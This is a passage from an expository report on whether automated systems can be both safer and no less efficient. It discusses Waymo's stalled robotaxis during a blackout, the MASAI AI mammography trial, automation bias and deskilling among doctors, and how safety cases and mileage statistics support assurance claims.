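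At a hearing in March 2026, Jain said that Waymo could add remote assistants when demand rose, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. The supervisors were sceptical. An earthquake could be harder to handle than the blackout, because it might damage communications and roads as well as traffic lights when fire engines most need clear streets. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance.

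### Managing the cars as one system

Some of Waymo's stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written by Bryant Walker Smith for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suggests that this gridlock may be hard to clear if a company treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. If three cars in a line are all waiting for confirmation and a remote worker answers the third one first, it still can't move, and the answer may be out of date by the time the first two have gone. A system that tracked where all the cars were would put the first car first in the queue, or put cars blocking a fire station ahead of all the others.

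Smith wrote this within days of the blackout and presented it partly as speculation. He also considered whether the cars had lost their wireless connection or had rejected the advice they received. Waymo's later account supports his suggestion that requests exceeded the capacity to answer them, but does not establish whether poor queue management made the delays longer than necessary.

Smith also questions whether stopping in a traffic lane should count as an acceptable fallback. Level 4 in the usual classification covers cars that need no human driver within set conditions. He argues that a car belongs there only if it can keep moving safely or reach a safe state while it waits for help. A car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in the level below. Unlike such a car, the robot arm in a factory could stop without blocking anything behind it.

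When a fallback works poorly, people outside the company deal with some of the consequences. Smith describes firefighters and police officers as "effectively subsidizing" driverless cars. Waymo apologised for the disruption at the March hearing. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that both Waymo and city officials thought the company relied too much on emergency workers to move its disabled cars. Waymo's crash rate and fares do not reflect the time firefighters spend on this.

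### Crashes per mile and crashes in total

Even a fleet that never blocked a street could leave a city with more crashes, if it led to enough extra driving. Geary and Danks, in *Balancing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles*, made this argument in 2019 with a simplified version of US figures. People drive 3 trillion miles a year and one person dies for every 100 million miles, so 30,000 die. Driverless cars then cut the death rate by 10%, but driving rises by 20%, because people who couldn't drive before now travel and others switch from trains. The number of deaths becomes

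3.6 trillion × 0.9 / 100 million = 32,400

which is 2,400 more than before, although every mile is safer. The law of stretched systems predicts the same pressure in any organisation that gets a safer machine.

The larger the safety gain, the more extra driving it takes to cancel the benefit. An 11% increase in driving cancels the benefit of a 10% reduction in the rate. Driving would have to more than triple to cancel the benefit of the 68% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found. Geary and Danks had in mind regulators who might approve cars only about as safe as human drivers, and Waymo's record is much better than that.

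Empty miles use up part of the gain, however. With passengers aboard for 54% of its miles, and the crash rate that Teoh and colleagues found, Waymo would have about 2.4 crashes for every million miles it carries someone. The effect on the total depends on how those passengers would otherwise have travelled:

| What the Waymo ride replaces | Crashes per million passenger-carrying miles before | With Waymo | Change |
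|---|---|---|---|
| Driving one's own car | 4.1 | 2.4 | About 40% fewer |
| Ride-hailing with 40% empty miles | 6.8 | 2.4 | About 65% fewer |
| A trip nobody would have made | 0 | 2.4 | More crashes |

These figures are rough because they assume that every human driver has the average crash rate and apply California's share of empty miles to all four cities. If passengers would otherwise have driven themselves or not travelled, total crashes fall only when at least three-fifths of the miles replace their own driving. Teoh and colleagues likewise warn that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the population.

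Geary and Danks say that the total harm is what matters, but a higher total is not always a worse outcome, because crash figures leave out benefits such as a blind person now being able to visit friends. They accept that regulators might reasonably tolerate some extra harm for this reason. Alternatively, regulators could require driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers, or let fleets grow only as fast as their safety improves.

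### What a city would need to measure

Citywide crash totals cannot yet show whether Waymo reduces crashes. In 2024 its cars drove about 13.5 million of the 10.5 billion non-freeway miles in the San Francisco urban area, or roughly one mile in 780. Even if they had never crashed, the effect on the total would have been too small to distinguish from normal yearly variation.

A city could learn more if every operator publicly reported its crashes and miles each month, separating miles with a passenger from empty ones, along with when and where each car stopped in traffic, for how long, and how long it waited for remote help. Most of these records are not public. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes Waymo's reluctance to give such figures after the blackout, although SFMTA says the company has shared some data on stoppages.

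Operators cannot supply all the data needed, so the city would have to measure delays to buses, ambulances and other traffic, and ask passengers how they would have travelled if no driverless taxi had been available. To compare journey times, researchers could send a driverless taxi and a human-driven one between the same two places at the same time. A full account of costs would include the remote staff and the hours emergency workers spend moving the taxis.

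Waymo's expansion offers a chance to do this properly. Hubbard reports that in August 2026 California's regulator approved its service across 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego, with a gradual rollout. Cities could start measuring injuries and travel times before the cars arrive in large numbers, then compare districts that get the service early with similar districts that get it later. If injuries and average travel times for everyone on the road both fell in the early districts relative to the later ones, safety and performance would have improved together. Cities would need to report the worst days separately, because a yearly average could hide an evening like 20 December.

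## AI in cancer screening and the doctors who use it

Breast cancer screening offers better evidence than driverless taxis on whether gains from AI last in actual use. Swedish researchers tested AI-assisted screening in a large randomised trial in which radiologists made the final decisions. Missing a cancer is a failure at the task and endangers the patient, so safety and accuracy largely overlap. Efficiency is a separate matter, and the trial tested whether radiologists could read far fewer images without missing more cancers. It could not test how working with AI for many years would affect radiologists' skill or their numbers.

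### Two readers for each mammogram

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. They normally work independently, with arbitration if they disagree, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. If the image still looks suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests. A recall that finds no cancer is a false positive.

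The second reader catches some cancers that the first misses, but most of this work is confirming that women do not have cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a shortage of radiologists in screening programmes, where they read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer.

### How the MASAI trial divided the work

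*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial at four sites in southwest Sweden. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Only 172 women opted out, so the participants were close to a normal screening population.

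In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The program also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the image before turning on the marks. When the software failed, radiologists used ordinary double reading.

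The table combines these results with the final ones, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
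| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and needed 44% fewer readings, while the number of false positives hardly changed. Radiologists still used their own judgment, recalling only 38.9% of the women whose images the program placed in its highest-risk category, a small subset of the images that scored 10.

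The 44% saving is in the number of readings. Radiologists may have saved less than 44% of their time, because high-risk images may take longer to read. Hernström and colleagues also note that the software's cost affects whether the saving is worth the money.

### Cancers found and cancers missed

Finding more cancers is not always good for patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and a woman diagnosed with one gets treatment she did not need. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and they can rarely identify it in an individual patient, so researchers look at which types of cancer account for an increase in detection.

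Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, an obvious candidate for overdiagnosis. AI-supported screening found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade, so the increase may include some overdiagnosis.

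Interval cancers are a better test of safety. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If single reading missed dangerous cancers, the screening results alone would not reveal them, but many would appear later as interval cancers.

The rates in the table correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The ratio of the rates is 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues call this "non-inferior", meaning that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than 20%, the margin they had set in advance. The upper end of the interval is an 18% increase, so the result passed narrowly.

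A non-inferior result may still be slightly worse. An 18% increase, the upper end of the confidence interval, would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, while the lower end would mean about 62 fewer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". This overstates the evidence, because chance could easily produce a difference of 11 women.

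An interval cancer does not always mean that a radiologist missed something. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found signs of cancer in only 31%. If the same share applied in Sweden, better reading could have caught about 29 of the control group's 93 interval cancers. With so few avoidable cases, an improvement is hard to detect even in a large trial.

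Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. The rise is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers but still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so most of the rise came from the extra cancers found at screening.

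Those extra cancers far exceed the reduction of about 11 in interval cancers. The other 65 are probably due to a mixture of overdiagnosis, chance and earlier detection of cancers that the next screening round would have found.

### Why fewer readings could find more cancers

Ordinary double reading assigns two readers to every image, although a few images contain most of the cancers. An invented example shows how giving some images more readers than others can improve both safety and efficiency. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 100 have a cancer that is visible on the mammogram. AI labels 1,000 images high-risk, and these contain 80 of the cancers. One reader finds 70% of visible cancers, two find 80% and three find 85%. On high-risk images, two readers find 90% when they can see the AI's marks.

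| Arrangement | Readings | Cancers found, high-risk images | Cancers found, other images | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers for every image | 20,000 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Two for high-risk images, one for others | 11,000 | 64 | 14 | 78 |
| Three for high-risk images, one for others | 12,000 | 68 | 14 | 82 |
| Two with AI marks for high-risk images, one for others | 11,000 | 72 | 14 | 86 |

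If the programme removes the second reader from low-risk images, it saves 9,000 readings but misses two more cancers, so this step alone is a trade-off. Using 1,000 of the saved readings to give high-risk images a third reader finds four more cancers. With both changes, the programme finds more cancers than it did originally, with 40% fewer readings.

The gain depends on how well the AI ranks the images. With three readers for high-risk images, the programme does better than ordinary double reading only if those images contain at least 67 of the 100 cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers detected at screening in Norway, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers.

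MASAI was closer to the last row of the table than to the row with three readers. High-risk images had two readers, as they would have without AI, but their share of initial readings rose from about 7% to about 13%. The second readers that MASAI removed had contributed little. No image had more readers than before, so the extra cancers detected must have come mainly from how radiologists used the scores and marks.

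Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to create a "beneficial bias", in which a high score makes a radiologist look harder and a low score makes them less likely to recall a healthy woman. An eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* supports this explanation. With AI, radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%) but spent longer on the area containing the cancer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). Total reading time did not change significantly.

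How a clinic uses the AI seems to matter as well. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, that found only 4 to 5% more cancers with AI. They suggest that MASAI may have done better because it used different software and because its radiologists could see the AI's scores and marks while reading. In the earlier Swedish study, the AI was a separate third reader. DOTmed reports that doctors recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist. These figures suggest that doctors sometimes discount the AI's advice, though they can also follow it too readily.

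### When the AI misses a cancer

A low AI score that wrongly reassures a radiologist can cause harm within seconds. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 with AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed.

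The median reader found 71% of those 14 cancers without AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers also paused on these images slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

Readers were more accurate with AI even on healthy women's images that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them with AI and 21% without it. This may be because each mark came with a suspicion score, and a low score could reassure readers about an area that already worried them.

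The harm in ordinary screening is probably smaller than in the experiment. The AI had missed the cancer in nearly a quarter of the cases, and the readers had little experience using AI. All of them also did the unaided round first, and they recalled fewer women the second time in both groups of images, so a general change between rounds could explain part of the result.

If AI misses 10 of every 100 visible cancers and readers' sensitivity for those 10 falls by 32 percentage points, readers would miss about three more cancers. To make up for this, AI would have to raise their sensitivity for the other 90 by about 3.6 points. MASAI measured the combined effect of such losses and gains, because its results already include any cancers its radiologists missed by trusting a low score. The experiment by Taib and colleagues therefore shows how the benefit could disappear if the AI became less accurate,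 but it does not overturn the trial.

Showing radiologists the AI's advice only after they have read the image may not protect them much from its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the AI's recommendations. Radiologists followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before reading the image, and changed a correct first impression to match it in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards. Explaining the AI's advice cut both figures by about half.

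Lowering the AI's threshold would make it miss fewer cancers but produce more marks. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, median reading time was 25 seconds for images with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A programme that lowers the threshold trades efficiency for safety, as the warehouse did when it adjusted detector A.

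### Polish doctors working without AI

The possible loss of skill takes longer to study. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) reviews a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues of doctors at four Polish centres who worked without AI after they had started using it.

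The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some dates but not others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

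The study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Zhou points out that it is unclear how all the patients in the later group came to be examined without AI. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and a hurried examination finds fewer adenomas.

The patients differed too, but one difference should have raised the detection rate rather than lowered it. The share of women dropped from 62% to 55%, and endoscopists find adenomas more often in men. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before.

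It is less clear that patients were worse off. Doctors found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods, and they found cancer in 0.8% of examinations before and 1.2% after. Advanced adenomas and cancers are too rare for a study of this size to settle the question.

### The evidence from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill from using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 mm.

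| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower at the end (confidence interval: 24% lower to 12% higher). That range excludes the 31% fall estimated in Poland, but the Polish estimate is uncertain, and the fall there could be as small as 11%.

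The two studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on AI, since it did not improve their results. The trial is weaker evidence about beginners, because three of the seven beginners performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and beginners would normally improve with practice anyway.

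Randomised trials lean towards AI helping doctors find advanced growths. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which doctors found such growths in 12.7% of patients when using AI and 11.5% without it. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which is weaker evidence on this point, leans the other way. Doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline during the study, but they found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the examinations without AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy* about the study, suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths.

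Together, these studies make a temporary loss of unaided skill plausible but do not establish a lasting one. They may not apply to mammograms, because they are about colonoscopy, in which a doctor has to steer a camera and inspect a moving image.

### What MASAI could not test about skill and staffing

The radiologists in the MASAI trial had unusually good conditions for keeping their skills. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so they kept practising without AI throughout the trial. A radiologist who trains in a clinic that always uses AI would have neither advantage.

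The trial's results hint that detection rates changed over time. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim results for the first 80,033 women, with 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. Subtracting these from the final totals gives roughly 7.2 and 4.5 per 1,000 among women screened later. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use AI better, which would explain the rise in the AI group. A loss of unaided skill could explain the fall in the control group, and would make AI look more beneficial than it was. But only about 60 cancers were found in the later control group, so the fall may well be due to chance.

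Clinics that adopt MASAI's method must also decide how to use the time they save. If everyone's workload fell by 44%, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would read about 2,800 and get less practice. If the clinic instead employs fewer radiologists, each gets as much practice as before, but the clinic has fewer people in reserve.

That reserve matters when the AI fails. Radiologists in MASAI did about 1.15 readings per woman with AI and 2.07 without it, so a clinic that returned to double reading would need about 80% more readings. Clinics could absorb this easily during the trial because the software failed for only 342 women and they were already double-reading half of all mammograms. A clinic that had cut its staff to match the lower workload would have to delay results or rely on single reading without AI.

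The saved time may also go into screening more women. Recent guidelines recommend extending screening to younger and older age groups, which would increase the workload in countries such as Germany. Woods's law predicts that health services will use the saved time this way. More women would benefit from screening, but radiologists would have no more time for difficult images than they do now.

### Follow-up that would settle the matter

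The next screening round could help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. If radiologists would otherwise have found MASAI's extra cancers later, the AI group should have fewer cancers in that round, especially large ones. If the AI group's total number of cancers stays higher for many years, some of the extra cancers were probably harmless. The comparison would be clearest if clinics read both groups' next mammograms in the same way. Showing an effect on deaths would take much longer and probably require more women.

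To test whether using AI erodes doctors' skill, researchers could introduce it at randomly chosen clinics first and at the others later. Every year, doctors at all the clinics would read a set of mammograms, some with known cancers, without AI. If accuracy declined only at the clinics with AI, that would be strong evidence of lost skill, and retesting after a few weeks without AI would show whether the loss was temporary. Researchers could run a similar test in colonoscopy with randomly assigned patients, recording inspection times and counting advanced growths and later cancers. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* names one large study, ACCEPT, that may help show whether AI reduces bowel cancer cases and deaths.

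Clinics also need to check the AI itself. In Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that experienced colleagues who are used to a reliable system may not notice when an update changes its performance. She recommends regularly testing the system on a separate set of images representing each institution's patients. If clinics also recorded interval cancers, the number of radiologists and the delays on days when the AI failed, they could tell whether using the AI to save time was still safe ten years later.

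## What it takes to assure that safety costs no efficiency

The MASAI trial enrolled more than 100,000 women, and its result on interval cancers still passed only narrowly. Road deaths are much rarer than interval cancers, so comparing them takes far more evidence. A developer may therefore struggle to prove at a reasonable cost that a system is safer and no less efficient. Engineers reduce the amount of testing by also arguing from the design why the system should be safe, and they present this argument with the test results in a safety case.

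### Building a safety case

In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) explain how to build a safety case for a machine that makes its own decisions, such as a delivery robot. Engineers begin by describing where the machine will work and what it will do there. The description needs the right level of detail. If it lists only "walls" in an office, for example, engineers may overlook translucent ones, which some laser sensors can't detect.

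The engineers then examine each decision the machine has to make. They compare what is true with what the machine believes, and work out what each possible action would lead to. These are some of the cases for a robot following a planned path:

| Object in the path | Robot believes there is one | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Goes around it | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stops and waits | May block others |
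| Yes | No | Continues | Collision |
| No | No | Continues | Safe |

The method treats some needless caution as a hazard. A car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there may be hit from behind. Hawkins and colleagues also cite an insulin pump whose alarms must not needlessly distract intensive-care nurses. Meeting such a requirement improves safety and saves time.

Next, the engineers write safety requirements for the whole machine and choose its fallbacks. For example, a shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might carry its passengers to a safe place at low speed. The engineers divide the requirements among the machine's parts, look for hazards that the design introduced, and test the parts and the finished machine. The safety case links each hazard to the requirements that address it and the evidence that the machine meets them.

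SACE does not specify how safe is safe enough. The UK's Law Commission consulted the public on three possible standards for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. SACE also covers only work done before a machine enters service, and concentrates on one machine at a time. Engineers could follow it closely and still miss a problem like the queue for remote help that stranded Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout.

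### From a missed stop sign to a test in fog

For parts that learn from data, SACE refers engineers to a companion method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates AMLAS with software that finds stop signs in a car's camera images.

The hazard is that the car misses a sign and drives into a junction. Engineers decide how many misses are acceptable, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful human driver, and how much distance the car needs to stop comfortably. In the example, they require the software to detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres. It must also make false detections in fewer than 1% of frames and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

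The engineers then turn these requirements into a target for training. The software must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, a measure that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. It must reach that score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when a sign is damaged or half hidden.

The training images must cover those conditions too. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the team removes images of signs not found on British roads. Too few of the images show heavy rain, so the team also adds artificial ones. After training many versions of the software, the team picks one with a good balance between missed signs and false detections.

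Testers then run the chosen version on images that its developers have not used, adding more and more artificial fog until the score drops below 0.90. If this takes thicker fog than the car should meet in normal use, the result supports the safety case. The team repeats the tests on the car's own computer, because compressing the software to fit may make it less accurate.

### How a good average can hide a danger

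A high average score can hide a dangerous pattern of errors. Suppose the car's camera takes ten frames a second. At 30 miles an hour, the car covers the last 80 metres before a sign in about six seconds, or 60 frames. Software that detects the sign in 95% of those frames, missing three scattered ones, will still detect it in plenty of time. But software that misses every frame of one sign in 20, and no frames of the others, has the same 95% score, and its car would drive through one stop sign in 20.

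Averaging across weather can cause the same problem. Suppose 95% of the test images show clear weather and the rest show fog. Software that detects signs in 98% of the clear images but only 40% of the foggy ones still averages 95%. AMLAS therefore requires tests in each condition. The single precision score has a similar weakness, because fewer false detections can offset missed signs. Paterson and colleagues say that engineers must show that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements. Reporting the three results separately would make this easier to check.

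The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe how its software then variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something unknown. It never kept one classification long enough to predict her path. The car would have scored well on a test that measured only whether its sensors detected objects.

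Even a correct answer can be unsafe if it misleads the person using it. When engineers applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, clinical use revealed a hazard they had missed during design. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

### Arguing that nothing was lost

A safety case does not show that a system is efficient. By design, AMLAS excludes requirements such as energy use unless they affect safety. Anyone who claims that a system is "safer and no less efficient" therefore needs an argument that covers efficiency as well as safety.

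Suppose the manager of the hypothetical warehouse from the start of this report replaces detector A, which was on its lenient setting, with detector B, and says that the change has made the warehouse safer without making it less efficient.

| Part of the argument | What the manager would need to show |
|---|---|
| Baseline and boundary | A was in good repair and sensibly adjusted, and the comparison covers the whole warehouse |
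| Greater safety | Fewer dangerous encounters lead to injuries |
| No loss of efficiency | Each hour and pound spent moves at least as many pallets, counting the price of B, its upkeep and its assurance |
| Behaviour in use | Workers still respond to B's alarms after several months |
| Costs to outsiders | Visiting lorry drivers and neighbouring firms face no extra danger or delay |
| Monitoring | Records would reveal faster driving, ignored alarms or failing sensors |

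Safety and efficiency need different amounts of evidence. B catches 97% of dangers and A catches 95%. To have a four-in-five chance of confirming that difference at the usual 95% confidence level, the manager would need about 1,500 dangerous encounters with each detector. Only one encounter in 100 is dangerous, so the manager would need about 150,000 encounters with each. Running both detectors on the same encounters would usually require fewer.

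For efficiency, the manager must first decide how small a loss would be acceptable. A short trial could easily miss a real loss, so finding no significant difference in one is not enough. Suppose the warehouse moves about 1,000 pallets a day, with a standard deviation of 50. If B makes no difference, about 13 days with each detector would probably be enough to rule out a loss of more than 5%. Ruling out a loss of more than 1% would take about 310 days with each. "No loss of efficiency" always means no loss larger than some stated amount. The radiologists' 20% margin for interval cancers was the same kind of limit, applied to safety.

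To find out whether outsiders are worse off, the manager could list the benefits and harms for each group of people affected. McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023), in *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, propose an argument of this kind to check that one group doesn't get the benefits while another bears the risks. They apply it to a city replacing its diesel buses with driverless electric vehicles, with separate assessments for people travelling alone, families with pushchairs and people with limited mobility. A total for the whole city could hide a worse service for one of these groups.

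Monitoring matters because any of these findings can go out of date. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking small breaches of safety as well as accidents. If a safety case assumes that a car stays at least a metre from pedestrians, the operator can count how often it comes closer. A rising count could reveal drift towards Rasmussen's edge of safe operation before anybody is hurt. The warehouse could also record how fast forklifts are moving when B sounds.

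### How many miles it takes

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Suppose human drivers are involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate at the time, and a driverless fleet has had none. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is

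e^(−rn)

To be 95% confident that the fleet's rate is below the human one, its operator needs enough miles that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of avoiding any deaths. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of passing the test by driving 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

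Showing that a car meets a stricter safety standard requires more driving. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the country's current total, would be a disaster. Demonstrating a death rate one-tenth of the human rate takes at least 2.75 billion miles. In an abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that some comparisons would need hundreds of billions of miles, more than companies could drive before releasing their cars to the public.

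Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, while carrying passengers and changing its software. Each change weakens the evidence, because slightly different software drove the earlier miles. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and gets new software every month. If only the current version's miles count, a month without a death shows only that the death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

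Discarding all the old evidence would be too strict, since most updates change little. If engineers can justify keeping 90% of the old evidence's weight after each update, the fleet's effective total is 10 million miles from this month, 9 million from last month, 8.1 million from the month before, and so on. That total never exceeds 100 million, however long the fleet drives. To reach 275 million, the engineers would have to justify keeping more than 96% after each update. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates for systems whose models keep changing, but engineers using them must still determine how much of the old evidence applies.

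### What can replace some of the testing

In aviation, the most serious failures must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies of the system running continuously. Aircraft makers avoid such long tests by examining how the system works.

If engineers know nothing else about a system, one that has run for n hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another n. But if they have studied the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, it will probably run for another 10n after the same test. They can then test for 10,000 hours, put a few systems into service for the next 100,000, and use that experience to justify wider use. This assumes that conditions won't change and that the confidence is well founded. Early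 users also face a higher estimated risk than later ones, though it should already be acceptable.

Learned software gets much less of this benefit because its developers usually can't explain its behaviour in enough detail to be 95% confident that it has no dangerous faults. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) argues that critical systems may need confidence orders of magnitude greater than everyday ones do, and that trying harder with everyday methods will not provide it. Engineers need different methods, such as adding simpler parts that limit what the learned ones can do.

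A simple, proven monitor can save a great deal of testing when it doesn't depend on learned software, which is the idea behind the Simplex architecture described earlier. A drone's monitor, for example, can use ordinary navigation equipment to keep the drone inside a permitted area. A car's monitor is harder to build without learned software because it must recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning. Existing emergency braking systems are simpler, but in tests by the American Automobile Association they helped only somewhat with rear-end collisions and not at all with sideways collisions at junctions.

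Engineers can multiply the failure rates of the main system and its monitor only if the two fail independently. If each fails once in 10,000 demands, they would then fail together once in 100 million. But if fog or an unusual object can confuse both, and the monitor fails in 1% of the situations that defeat the main system, they fail together once in a million. A monitor can also reduce efficiency, because a car may have to avoid a safe and efficient manoeuvre that would trigger the emergency brakes, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out.

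Simulation lets engineers test rare and dangerous events cheaply. This works only if the simulated world is close enough to the real one and somebody has thought of the right events. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her under a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which then dragged her along the road. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of tests would have included this event. A billion simulated miles without such an event would not have shown how the taxi would respond to it.

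Near-misses and other warning signs are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. If hard braking is 1,000 times as common as death, a fleet can gather useful data on it in thousands rather than millions of miles. But using this data to compare driverless cars with human drivers assumes that hard braking predicts deaths equally well for both. If driverless cars have half as many near-misses but each is four times as likely to kill someone, deaths will double. Near-misses are still worth investigating, because they can reveal faults. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even when some repairs are imperfect.

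### Whether safety cases work

Safety cases take time and money, but researchers know little about whether they prevent accidents. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the evidence as poor. Most of it consists of interviews, reviews of earlier papers and accounts of successful projects. Habli and Hawkins have spent years developing safety cases, and all three contributed to SACE, so these critics have good reason to think well of the method.

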